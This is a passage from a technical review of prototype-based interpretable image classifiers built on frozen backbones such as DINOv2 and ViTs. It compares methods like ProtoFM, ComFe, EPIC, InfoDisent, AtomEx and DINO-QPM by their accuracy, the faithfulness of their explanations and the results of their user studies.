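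|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, accuracy (%) | DINOv2 base | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| Stanford Cars, accuracy (%) | DINOv2 base | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, accuracy (%) | DINOv2 base | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| RSNA chest X-rays, AUC (%) | RAD-DINO | 86.1 | 88.4 |

The chest X-ray task is to detect signs of pneumonia, and RAD-DINO is a backbone specialised for such images. The 2.3-point loss on this task is consistent with the bird result, so the design seems to also work with a medical backbone, though one dataset is weak evidence.

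The probe figures for the first three datasets come from the original DINOv2 publication and are somewhat favorable to the probe. *DINO-QPM* explains that the DINOv2 evaluation could use the output of up to four layers and add the averaged patch tokens to the CLS token. A probe on the CLS token alone gets 87.9% on CUB. ProtoFM scores 3.3 points below the published probe figure on CUB, but only 1.6 points below the CLS-only probe.

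On Cars it beats the quoted probe by 4.2 points, which would be strange if ProtoFM were a restricted version of the probe. It isn't. ProtoFM has a trained projector and looks at patches one by one, whereas the probe sees them averaged at best. (With CLIP features, ProtoFM gets 93.6% on Cars but only 77.4% on CUB.)

### Consistent prototypes that miss the point

On FunnyBirds, Turbé and colleagues compared ProtoFM with PIP-Net and two other part-prototype models, ST-ProtoPNet and ProtoViT, chosen for their high accuracy. All three comparison models train their backbones.

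| | PIP-Net | ST-ProtoPNet | ProtoViT | ProtoFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Correctness | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Contrastivity | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Mean explainability, as published | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
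| Stability | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Prototypes per prediction | 2 | 20 | 504 | 6 |

The contrastivity row comes from a single test, *target sensitivity*. PIP-Net scores zero on it despite its perfect consistency. This may be because the first stage of its training, which uses no labels, teaches the network to recognise parts reliably whether or not they help with classification.

Another possible cause is that the test requires explanations for species the classifier has rejected. With two active prototypes and no negative weights, a rejected species may have no points to explain. But ProtoFM is also sparse and scored 0.99, so sparsity alone can't account for the zero.

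ProtoViT shows the opposite pattern, with a contrastivity of 0.92 and a consistency of 0.00. The zero may be partly due to how Turbé and colleagues measured consistency. They replaced the 72-pixel box with FunnyBirds' exact part outlines, and counted a part as marked only if the prototype's activation there, multiplied by the prototype's importance for the class, exceeded 0.1. A model that spreads its decision over 504 prototypes gives most of them little importance, so many may never reach that threshold. However, Turbé and colleagues also saw individual ProtoViT prototypes activate on different parts of different birds.

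Stability barely separates the four models. Of the three components of the FunnyBirds score, correctness is ProtoFM's weakest. Its 0.72 is only a moderate success, since 0.5 means no relation. One reason may lie in how the heat map divides the score. Turbé and colleagues give patch $i$ the following share of the score for class $c$:

$$\sum_n w_{cn}\, h_n\, \frac{A_{i,n}}{\sum_{j} A_{j,n}}$$

The shares sum exactly to the class score over all patches. But the formula distributes $h_n$ over every patch with some assignment to the prototype, while $h_n$ depends only on the $k$ highest activations, so a patch can receive credit for a score it did not affect.

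### How much of the score a user sees

Turbé and colleagues call the share of the class score that a sheet accounts for *score explained by composition*. In the notation above, for a sheet that displays the set of prototypes $S$, it is

$$\text{SEC}_c = \frac{\sum_{n \in S} w_{cn} h_n}{\sum_n w_{cn} h_n}$$

ProtoFM's sheets display four prototypes. If six prototypes contribute positively to a prediction, the top four must account for at least two thirds of the score. If all 504 of ProtoViT's prototypes contributed equally, four would account for 0.8%. In practice the contributions are unequal, so the top four would account for more.

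The measure works best for heads without negative weights. In a head like ProtoPNet's, where prototypes of other species can lower the score, the displayed contributions could add up to more than the whole score. The measure also relies only on the head's arithmetic, so a sheet can account for 95% of the score with four pictures that mean nothing to the user.

Turbé and colleagues addressed that problem with a small user study on CUB. For each of 77 prototypes, they drew 50 random images in which the prototype contributed to the prediction. People sorted these images into categories such as "breast". On average, 86% of a prototype's images fell into its most common category, and for 17 prototypes all of them did. They do not report how many people sorted the images. The study shows that people can name what most prototypes respond to, but it did not test whether the sheets help anyone predict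 or correct the classifier.

Some of the names are informative in themselves. One prototype responds to people in the photographs (82% of its images), and another responds to text such as a photographer's signature. The scoring sheet exposed the signature as a confounder, as it should.

### ComFe: components first, then classes

The head in *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) divides the image into five components and then compares each component, instead of each patch, with class prototypes.

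A *transformer decoder*, a trained network with two attention layers, finds the components. It starts from five learned query vectors, reads all the patch tokens and outputs five vectors $P_1, \dots, P_5$ for the image at hand. A softmax over cosine similarities gives the probability $p(P_j \mid z_i)$ that patch $z_i$ belongs to component $j$. A second softmax compares each component with all the class prototypes and gives $p(c \mid P_j)$. The two combine into a class probability for each patch:

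$$p(c \mid z_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} p(c \mid P_j)\, p(P_j \mid z_i)$$

Suppose a patch belongs 90% to the component for a bird's body, and that component matches the prototypes for an osprey with probability 0.8. The patch then gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "osprey" from this component. The image's probability for a class is the highest value for that class among its patches.

Each class has three prototypes, and a "background" class has as many as all the others combined, so the head uses 1,200 for CUB. During training, every image carries the background label as well as its own, which lets the head ignore uninformative regions without anyone outlining the bird. Mannix and colleagues used nearly the same settings on every dataset. Training the head for the largest backbone on CUB took half an hour on one GPU.

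The table compares ComFe with linear probes on frozen DINOv2 backbones of the same sizes. The probe figures again come from the DINOv2 publication.

| Backbone | Weights in ComFe's head | CUB: ComFe / probe (%) | Cars: ComFe / probe (%) | ImageNet: ComFe / probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 8 million | 87.6 / 88.1 | 91.1 / 81.6 | 83.0 / 81.1 |
| ViT-B/14 | 32 million | 88.3 / 89.6 | 92.6 / 88.2 | 85.6 / 84.5 |
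| ViT-L/14 | 57 million | 89.2 / 90.5 | 93.6 / 90.1 | 86.7 / 86.3 |

ComFe is slightly less accurate on birds, slightly more accurate on ImageNet and much more accurate on cars. With the base-size backbone, its Cars result is almost the same as ProtoFM's, although the two heads have little in common except that they are trained on patch tokens. The gain therefore more likely comes from the patch tokens and the extra trained layers than from either prototype design. ComFe's advantage on ImageNet shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.4 as the backbone grows.

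ComFe also does better than the probe on ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that ResNets tend to misclassify. It scores 26.4% against the probe's 18.9% with the smallest backbone, and 55.0% against 52.0% with the largest. Mannix and colleagues note that earlier work found that patch tokens improve robustness.

On CUB, ComFe is two points more accurate than ProtoFM with a backbone of the same size (88.3% against 86.3%), while Zhu and colleagues' clustered part prototypes get 78.0% without gradient training. But ComFe's classifier head is about 25 times as large as ProtoFM's, and the extra weights make it harder to interpret. Its explanation begins with five component vectors, and nothing explains how the decoder computed them. A loss term pulls these vectors towards the patches they represent, but the decoder takes the whole image as input, so the vector for a bird's body may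 also contain information about its head.

This complicates an odd finding from ComFe, which classifies the heads of birds in CUB as background because one of its background prototypes has come to represent the heads of many species. It does so even though one component reliably covers the head, with a second covering the wings and tail, a third the body, and the last two the surroundings. The same happens with the roofs and upper cabins of some cars. A heat map that leaves the head dark looks implausible to anyone who identifies birds by their heads. It may still be faithful to the final comparison, but it does not prove that the head had no influence.

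Mannix and colleagues tested the faithfulness of ComFe's explanations by removing regions from pet photographs. ComFe classified the image as background when they removed the regions marked as informative, but its output stayed similar when they removed other regions. They show only individual examples, not an average over a test set.

The random starting point also affects the explanation. On Food-101, a dataset of photographed dishes, some training runs produced models that classified a dish by what surrounded it. These models tended to be less accurate, but they still worked, and Mannix and colleagues found a probable reason in the backbone. They clustered the DINOv2 tokens of two photographs, one of churros and one of a burger, both on white plates, and the two plates fell into different clusters. The plate's tokens evidently contained information about the food, so a head could recognise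 churros from patches that show only the plate.

### ProtoQuant: a fixed vocabulary of patches

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) learns the prototypes before the classifier. It builds a *codebook*, a list of vectors meant to cover everything the backbone outputs, with about ten vectors per class as a rule of thumb. The first stage of training matches each image patch to the vector with the highest cosine similarity and moves that vector closer to the patch. This stage uses no class labels and works much like k-means.

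In the second stage, the codes stay fixed. A softmax over the similarities gives the probability that the patch at position $(i,j)$ is an instance of code $m$:

$$p_{ij}(m) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z_{ij}, c_m)/\alpha)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(\cos(z_{ij}, c_{m'})/\alpha)}$$

The printed formula multiplies by $\alpha$, but Janusz and colleagues write that smaller values sharpen the choice, which is true only if the formula divides by $\alpha$. The remaining steps follow PIP-Net. Each code's presence score is its highest probability in the image, and non-negative weights turn these scores into class scores. The classifier thus uses graded similarities to the codes rather than strictly replacing each patch with one code.

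Janusz and colleagues tested strict replacement as a check on the codebook, swapping each patch of a CUB image for its nearest code and running the original classification layer on the result. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, accuracy was 84.6% with 500 codes and 87.4% with 4,000, compared with 88.4% for the unaltered features. A few thousand typical patches can therefore describe these birds almost as well as the original features.

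| Dataset | Backbone | ProtoQuant (%) | Original classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 84.5 |
| CUB | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| CUB | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 80.1 | 80.7 |

The accuracy losses are small, but "frozen" means less here than it does for ProtoFM and ComFe. Janusz and colleagues start from a complete classifier for the target dataset and replace its last layer. The ImageNet backbones had already been trained on ImageNet's labels. On CUB, the original classifier already distinguished 200 bird species, and 84.5% is an accuracy that a ResNet-50 normally reaches only after finetuning on birds. The backbones had therefore most likely adapted to the task before they were frozen, as in KMEx. The table shows how much accuracy is lost when a codebook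 replaces a linear layer, but not how the method would perform on general-purpose features.

The accuracy also depends on using many codes at once. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, Janusz and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted codes for each species:

| Codes kept per species | Codebook unchanged (%) | Codebook retrained after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.8 | – |
| 50 | 85.1 | – |
| 10 | 67.2 | 86.1 |
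| 5 | 56.1 | 78.2 |
| 1 | 31.3 | 42.0 |

With the original codebook, a sheet of ten codes would therefore leave out evidence that the classifier needs. Retraining the codes recovers nearly all the accuracy with ten codes per species. But the retrained codes also depend on the class labels, so they no longer simply summarise the patches the backbone produces, which was the reason for using a codebook.

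Janusz and colleagues also report *purity*, the share of a prototype's ten closest patches that show the same annotated bird part. ProtoQuant's average purity is 0.47, about the same as the original ProtoPNet's 0.46, so a typical prototype still mixes several parts. ProtoQuant's prototypes respond unusually little to image changes outside the region they mark.

### One concept per patch, without labels

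*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) adds a head to a frozen DINOv2 that assigns every image location to exactly one part concept. The head selects at most 16 concepts per image from a vocabulary of 1,024. One code identifies the concept, and a second records how the part in this image differs from a typical one, such as how one wheel differs from the typical wheel. A small transformer learns to reconstruct the backbone's summary of the image from these codes and their positions, so the whole system can train without class labels.

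On ImageNet, a linear probe gets 83.2% from the reconstruction and 83.4% from the original features, so the part description evidently keeps nearly all the information the probe uses. However, the decision is less readable than ProtoFM's, because the transformer mixes all the parts into one vector before the probe classifies it, and no part contributes a fixed number of points to the decision. The 83.4% is also 1.1 percentage points lower than the probe result that Mannix and colleagues quote for a DINOv2 of the same size. A one-point difference between a readable head and a probe from another publication therefore means little.

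### Prototypes without a projector

In *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026) had 1,109 camera-trap images to train on and worried that extra trained layers would overfit. They therefore placed their prototypes directly in the feature space of a frozen DINOv3, without a projector or decoder.

Each of their 96 prototypes is a set of 4 to 12 vectors, because a curved horn or a neck covers an irregular group of patches. The vectors in a set compete for patches. Without competition, the vectors for the left and right horn could both match the sharper horn, counting the same evidence twice. A vector with no good match can be left unmatched, for example when a gazelle in profile shows only one horn. It still counts in the average, so a missing part lowers the prototype's score.

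On 240 test images, prototypes made of sets of vectors reached a macro-F1 of 0.878. This score averages the results for the two sexes and penalises both missed and false identifications. A linear probe reached 0.891, and a version with one vector per prototype reached 0.838. The sets misclassified about three more images than the probe and about nine fewer than the single vectors. The comparison is fairer than most because all three methods use identical features, but the test set is too small to show whether the sets or the probe is more accurate.

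Boneh Shitrit and colleagues found that the most influential prototypes included horns, necks and bodies, but also three that responded to habitat. Vegetation can indicate an animal's sex because males and females behave differently and the cameras stand in different places. After the researchers removed the three habitat prototypes and briefly retrained the classifier, macro-F1 fell slightly to 0.874, while accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.2%.

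They conclude that the classifier relies on the animal's anatomy and not on its surroundings. The test images give this some support, because they come from cameras not used for training. Deleting the prototypes that visibly mark vegetation is weaker evidence. If a plate's tokens can contain information about the food on it, a neck's tokens can contain information about the bushes behind it, and the deletion would not remove that information. A more direct test would be to put the same gazelle in front of a different background and see whether the scores of the horn and neck prototypes change.

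## Adding prototypes to a classifier that is already trained

The heads described so far can give different predictions from an ordinary classifier on the same features. The alternative is to keep an existing classifier's predictions and rewrite its last step in terms of prototypes. (KMEx also starts from a trained network, but it replaces the final layer, so some predictions change.) For one common type of network, the rewriting can be exact.

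### Changing the basis of the last layer

In many networks, including ResNets, the backbone produces a vector $z_i$ of $D$ numbers at each of $N$ locations. The network averages these vectors, and a linear layer with weights $A$ turns the average into class scores. Each of the $D$ positions in the vector is a channel. A single channel is usually hard to interpret because training spreads a property such as blue plumage over many channels.

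Now take any invertible $D \times D$ matrix $U$. Multiply every $z_i$ by $U$ and replace $A$ with $AU^{-1}$:

$$AU^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i U z_i\Big) = AU^{-1}U\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i\Big) = A\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i\Big)$$

Averaging is linear, so $U$ moves outside the sum and cancels. All class scores stay the same for every image, but the channels are now mixtures of the old ones, and a researcher can choose $U$ to make them easier to illustrate.

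Adding prototypes this way requires linear pooling followed by a single linear layer. It fails with max pooling, because mixing channels before taking the maximum gives a different result from mixing them afterward. In a standard ViT, the head takes only the CLS token as input. The same algebra works on that token, but the new channels would have no location in the image, so they could not point to a part.

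Preserving the predictions does not show that the new channels are meaningful. Suppose the first row of $U$ is the row of $A$ that computes the score for "goose". The first new channel is then the goose score, and its "prototypes" are the training images with the highest goose scores. The explanation is exact and complete, but a user learns nothing from it. Any particular $U$ therefore needs other evidence to support it.

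### EPIC: training only the basis

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, choose $U$ by maximising a quantity they call purity. (It is unrelated to ProtoQuant's purity, which depends on annotated bird parts.) For channel $k$, they take the vector $p$ at the location where that channel is strongest and compute

$$\text{purity} = \frac{p_k}{\lVert p \rVert}$$

This equals 1 if all the other channels are zero there. Training updates only $U$ and leaves the backbone and the original linear layer fixed.

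A channel's prototypes are the training images with the highest total activation in that channel. These change as $U$ changes, so Borycki and colleagues recompute them every two epochs, reducing their number from 100 to five over 20 epochs. To explain a prediction, they show the channels that contribute most to the predicted class, each with its five training images and a box around the location where its activation is strongest.

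EPIC leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged, as expected from the algebra, at 80.8% with a ResNet-50 and 83.7% with Swin-S, a transformer that averages its final tokens. Training takes up to 16 hours on one GPU. EPIC needs training images both to fit $U$ and to display prototypes, although Borycki and colleagues object that readable-by-design models cannot be added to a deployed network if its training data are unavailable.

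The rewritten layer is exact, but the sheet shows the user only a handful of its channels, out of 2,048 in a ResNet-50. It also leaves out channels whose average is negative, even if a negative weight makes them count in favour of the class. The box marks one location, although the average covers all 49, so if a channel is weakly active over the whole background, most of its contribution could come from outside the box.

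Borycki and colleagues tested the sheets on 60 people per dataset. Participants saw an image with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. On CUB, they accepted 61.1% of the correct predictions but rejected only 29.4% of the wrong ones. These rates average 45%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, the average was 54%. In a second test, participants saw explanations for the network's top two classes and had to identify the one it had predicted. They were right 55.0% of the time on CUB and 56.8% on ImageNet. The exact decomposition therefore helped people very little in judging the network, perhaps because a sheet that shows only supporting evidence can make a wrong answer look reasonable.

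### Splitting each class's weights into parts

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, use the same linearity differently. They leave the channels alone and split the weight vector $v$ of each class into a few prototypes:

$$v = \tilde p_1 + \tilde p_2 + \dots + \tilde p_k$$

The class score is then the sum of $k$ smaller scores, each with its own heat map. With three prototypes per bird species, the maps tend to cover the head, wing and belly. The network's weights don't change, so its predictions stay exactly the same.

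The prototypes come from three steps:

1. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the features of a class's images as sums of $k$ vectors $p_i$. Nothing can be subtracted in these sums, which encourages the vectors to represent separate parts.
2. A least-squares fit scales the vectors so that $\sum_i \alpha_i p_i$ comes as close as possible to $v$.
3. An optimiser divides the remainder, $R = v - \sum_i \alpha_i p_i$, among the prototypes. It tries to keep the heat map of each added piece similar to that of the prototype it joins.

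Most of the classifier's accuracy depends on the remainder. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, the scaled parts alone reach 16.4% accuracy with three prototypes per class and 28.4% with ten. Adding the remainder restores the original 75.1% in both cases. The factorisation finds what images of a class have in common, but much of what separates the class from others is in the remainder. Matching heat maps make it plausible that the piece added to a "wing" prototype concerns the wing, but they do not show which property of the wing it measures or whether that property resembles the one the factorisation found.

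The finished prototypes score well on measures of location. On CUB with a ResNet-34, Tan and colleagues report a consistency of 62.3% and a stability of 79.5%, compared with 52.9% and 66.3% for the network that Huang and colleagues designed to improve those two scores.

The method needs averaged features, so for a ViT, Tan and colleagues feed the average of the final tokens into the head. This classifier reaches 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.7% using the CLS token. The method exactly preserves the predictions of the averaged-token classifier, but a user who wanted to explain the CLS classifier loses 4.4 points of accuracy by switching.

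### InfoDisent: a new decision on the same backbone

Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, also freeze the backbone and multiply its features by a trained matrix $U$, which they restrict to rotations. But they then replace the average of each channel $K$ with

$$\max(\text{ReLU}(K)) - \max(\text{ReLU}(-K))$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Only the highest positive and the lowest negative value in the channel count. They also require the class weights to be non-negative, and they train $U$ and these weights on the labelled dataset. $U$ no longer cancels, so InfoDisent is a new classifier with its own predictions.

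In return, each channel's contribution comes from at most two locations, so a box around the strongest location marks where the positive evidence in the score came from. EPIC's box is not guaranteed to do this. The method works with any backbone that outputs a grid of features, including ViTs.

The cost in accuracy on ImageNet varies widely:

| Backbone | Original classifier (%) | InfoDisent (%) | Loss (points) |
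|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 13.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 7.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4 | 82.8 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| MaxViT | 83.4 | 83.3 | 0.1 |

Struski and colleagues write that InfoDisent matches the classical models on ImageNet, which is true for MaxViT but clearly not for the ResNets. For the ViT, part of the 1.9-point loss may come from switching from the CLS token to the patch tokens, which a location-based method presumably has to use. On uncropped CUB bird images, the new head even raises a ResNet-34's accuracy, from 76.0% to 78.3%.

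People also did better with InfoDisent's explanations of bird predictions than with EPIC's. In the same two tests, participants using InfoDisent's explanations on CUB accepted 80.7% of correct predictions and rejected 42.7% of wrong ones, averaging 62%, and they identified the chosen class 64.7% of the time. InfoDisent's lead was much smaller on ImageNet, at about 3.5 points on the first test's average and 2.5 points on the second test. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different participants and explained different predictions.

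### AtomEx: imitating a frozen ViT with a scorecard

Neither exact method can explain an ordinary ViT by its parts without changing what the head reads. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, instead leave the ViT alone and train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates its decisions. Each surrogate covers one class and predicts whether that class is the network's top choice. Building one for a ViT-B/16 takes four steps:

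1. Run the frozen ViT on 16 slightly shifted copies of each image and interleave the patch tokens. This gives a grid of 56 by 56 points instead of 14 by 14.
2. Assign every point to the nearest of 20 trained prototypes. Ten of the resulting groups can take part in the explanation, and the other ten absorb irrelevant regions.
3. Train the prototypes together with a small convolutional network that receives only the maps of the ten usable groups. It learns to reproduce the ViT's yes-or-no answer, and each group can count only for the class or only against it. A penalty on the length of the groups' boundaries keeps them compact.
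4. Fix the groups and replace the small network with a scorecard.

The standard scorecard uses only groups that count in favour of the class. If group $k$ covers a share $a_k$ of the image, the card accepts the image when

$$\sum_k p_k \, \mathbf{1}[a_k > m_k] \ge T$$

Group $k$ earns a whole number of points, $p_k$, if its share exceeds the threshold $m_k$. The total required is $T$. One card for "school bus" requires 5 points. A photo of a bus earns 14, from groups such as yellow panels and rows of windows. Tredowicz and colleagues chose these names after inspecting the groups. A photo of an ambulance earns 2, for its wheels.

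#### How well the cards match the network

Over 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the cards reach 98.4% *balanced fidelity*, the average of their agreement with the ViT on images it accepts and on images it rejects. The small convolutional networks reach 98.9%, so the simplification lowers balanced fidelity by about half a point. Of the 60 cards (three per class), 58 use four to six groups.

The 98.4% is high mainly because most of the rejected images are easy. For each class, ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of that class and 49,950 of other classes. A card that wrongly accepted 1.6% of the images the network rejects would accept about 800 of them, compared with the roughly 50 images it should accept. The mistakes are concentrated in similar classes. When the ViT rejects an image from one of the five nearest classes, the cards also reject it only 62% of the time on average, and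 the beagle cards only 16%. A beagle card gives points for dog parts that other hounds share, and it cannot subtract points. Allowing negative points raises the 16% to 31%.

The cards also poorly predict how the ViT responds to edited images. Replacing the pixels of one supporting group changed the ViT's decision in 8.1% of the edits for beagles and 6.5% for school buses. The card's decision changed in only 2.4% of those cases for beagles and 10.1% for school buses. Pasting a piece of a school bus into another image changed the card's decision in 14.1% of cases but the ViT's in only 0.2%. The points therefore do not measure what each part contributes to the ViT's decision, and Tredowicz and colleagues describe the cards as surrogates, not verified causal accounts.

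The imitation works better when the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. On a chest X-ray network with a separate output for each finding, when the edits removed supporting groups, the surrogates (before they were simplified into cards) reproduced 72% of the changed decisions for fluid around the lungs and 59% for fluid in the lungs. On ImageNet, the network rejects "beagle" when one of the 999 other classes scores higher, and a card for beagles doesn't include those scores.

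#### Comparison with attribution maps

Tredowicz and colleagues compared AtomEx with nine attribution methods on the same ViT, trimming each map to the same area as AtomEx's supporting groups. They measured how much of the marked region lies inside a box around the object. They also replaced the region with pixels from another image, measured how often the ViT's decision changed, and subtracted the rate for a region of the same shape elsewhere. The table includes three of the nine methods and a plain disk in the centre of the image.

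| Method | Inside box, beagle / bus (%) | Extra decision changes, beagle / bus (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AtomEx | 95.0 / 94.7 | 70 / 70 |
| LeGrad | 98.3 / 96.5 | 72 / 74 |
| AttnLRP | 90.1 / 87.2 | 88 / 83 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.7 / 64.1 | 14 / 9 |
| Centred disk | 95.7 / 81.6 | 24 / 6 |

The box test measures plausibility, but it is nearly useless on beagles because a disk does as well as AtomEx. The replacement test is closer to measuring faithfulness, and AttnLRP does best on it, although its maps extend outside the object more often. Taken together, AtomEx's groups are about as good as LeGrad at marking a region the ViT depends on. Small differences are weak evidence because there are only 43 beagle and 49 bus photographs.

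Unlike a heat map, a scorecard gives people a rule, but they found it hard to apply. Thirty participants studied three cards with solved examples and then predicted the ViT's answers on 24 new photographs. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for applying the cards perfectly.

### Keeping the decision or replacing it

The argument for keeping a trained classifier's decisions unchanged is that people already use that classifier and need its decisions explained. A more readable classifier that makes different decisions does not explain them. Replacing a ResNet-50 with InfoDisent would also add about 6,500 errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. To make up for them, InfoDisent's explanations would have to help users catch at least that many errors. In the user study, people missed 45% of InfoDisent's wrong ImageNet predictions and doubted 40% of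 its correct ones. Rudin objects to explaining a trained model on the grounds that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model. This objection has little force against EPIC or Tan and colleagues' method, because their rewritten layer does equal the original and could be used in its place.

The argument for replacing the decision is that a network trained without regard for readability may have no short explanation. Its positive and negative evidence can be spread over thousands of channels and every location, and a change of basis may not gather it into a few meaningful pieces. Limits such as non-negative weights or one location per prototype simplify the decision itself, but they have an effect only if some predictions change. A readable head also lets its owner correct the classifier. Deleting a prototype for a photographer's signature removes its points from the decision, whereas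 deleting a group from an AtomEx card leaves the ViT unchanged.

Exact rewriting preserves the accuracy of a network that averages its features, so a new head is worth adding only if it is easier to use. The bird studies give limited evidence that it is. The choice is harder for a ViT with a CLS head, because InfoDisent loses 1.9 points on ImageNet, while AtomEx loses none but is unreliable on similar classes, which are the main difficulty in a dataset like CUB. For fine-grained tasks, InfoDisent is probably the better choice despite its small loss in accuracy.

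Someone building a new classifier on a frozen ViT can avoid this choice by training a linear probe on averaged patch tokens. Both exact methods would then apply to the probe without changing its predictions. It is unclear whether the resulting prototypes would be meaningful, because Borycki et al. and Tan et al. tested networks already trained on the target classes, not general-purpose features.

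## Describing each class by a handful of localised features

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) made the final layer of an ImageNet classifier easier to understand by reducing most of its weights to zero. Each class then used 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. People saw five of a class's features and had to pick which of three photographs the classifier scored highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary layer; guessing would give 33%.

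A group at Leibniz University Hannover has since cut the number to about five features per class, drawn from a shared set of 50. At that size, the whole decision layer fits in a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. A user can look up how the classifier tells two species apart without first running it on an image.

### From sparse weights to a table of ticks

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) chose five features per class because people can consider only about seven things at once. To build their SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision"), they train a network on the task, select 50 of its features and fit a sparse layer to them with Wong and colleagues' solver. They then fix that layer and retrain the rest of the network so that the features adapt to it. On CUB, a ResNet-50 with all its features reaches 86.6% accuracy. The sparse layer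 alone lowers this to 81.7%, and retraining the features raises it to 84.0%.

Two later models simplify the weights. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) lets a feature count for a class, against it or not at all, and repeats the assignment and retraining several times. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) either assigns a feature to a class or doesn't, and assigns exactly five to every class, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. The table below gives results with a ResNet-50 on CUB images cropped to the bird.

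| Model | Possible weights | Features per class | CUB (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Any | 2,048 | 86.6 | 76.1 |
| Sparse layer on fixed features | Any | 5 on average | 78.0 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | Any | 5 on average | 84.5 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | For, against, neutral | 5 on average | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| QPM | Tick or blank | Exactly 5 | 85.1 | 74.2 |

Five features per class are far too few for ImageNet when the features are fixed. The other three sparse models retrain the features and lose only 2 to 3.5 points.

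Retraining also seems to reduce reliance on the background. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB that gives each species its own kind of scenery in the training images and random scenery in the test images. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 39.4% on it, and a sparse layer on fixed features gets 36.0%. The SLDD-Model gets 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. Sparsity alone evidently did not help, whereas training the features under a sparse layer did. (Both models also use a loss term that spreads the features over the image, which may account for part of the gain.)

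This is awkward for a frozen backbone, whose features cannot adapt to anything.

### An adapter between the backbone and the table

In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn solve the problem with a trainable network on top of the backbone, which adapts in its place. The classifier processes and learns from photographs as follows:

1. A frozen base-size DINOv2 turns the image into 256 patch tokens. The classifier ignores the CLS token.
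2. The adapter, a network with four layers, turns each token into 512 new numbers. Arranged by patch, these form 512 feature maps of 16 by 16 cells.
3. Average pooling reduces each map to a single number, the value of that feature for the image.
4. In the first stage of training, an ordinary linear layer turns the 512 values into class scores. The adapter and this layer train together for 40 passes through the data.
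5. A quadratic program then selects 50 of the 512 features and assigns five of them to each class.
6. The adapter trains for another 50 passes with this assignment fixed.

With 2,048 units in each hidden layer, the adapter has about 11 million weights. It is small compared with the backbone, but larger than ProtoFM's whole head or the transformer block that Zhu and colleagues add. Unlike that block, the adapter processes each patch separately, so any mixing of information between patches happens earlier, inside DINOv2.

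Average pooling ties each feature to its map. Let $F_{p,d}$ be the value of feature $d$ at patch $p$, and $S_c$ the five features of class $c$. The class score is

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_{d \in S_c} f_d = \frac{1}{256} \sum_{p} \sum_{d \in S_c} F_{p,d}$$

The five maps therefore add up exactly to the score. When shown to the user in full, they avoid the problems with ProtoFM's heat map, which can credit a patch that had no effect on the score, and EPIC's box, which can leave out most of the evidence.

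### Choosing the features

The quadratic program comes from QPM. Let $s_d$ be 1 if the program selects feature $d$, and let $w_{c,d}$ be 1 if it assigns that feature to class $c$. All other values are 0. The program looks for the choice that maximises

$$\sum_{c,d} a_{c,d}\, w_{c,d}\, s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{d,d'}\, s_d\, s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\, s_d$$

subject to three constraints:

$$\sum_d s_d = 50, \qquad \sum_d w_{c,d}\, s_d = 5 \;\text{ for every } c, \qquad \sum_d w_{c,d}\, w_{c',d}\, s_d < 5 \;\text{ for every } c \neq c'$$

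In the first term, $a_{c,d}$ is the correlation between the value of the feature and membership of the class over the training images. The second term penalises pairs of features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features that are active in a small area. The last constraint prevents two classes from having the same five features, because the classifier could not tell such classes apart. This constraint is easy to satisfy, since 50 features allow about 2.1 million sets of five.

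The table for CUB has 200 species with five ticks each, which makes 1,000 ticks, or 20 per feature on average. This discourages features that detect only one species. Norrenbrock and colleagues criticise PIP-Net because some of its features are active almost exclusively for one class, so that class is in effect described by itself.

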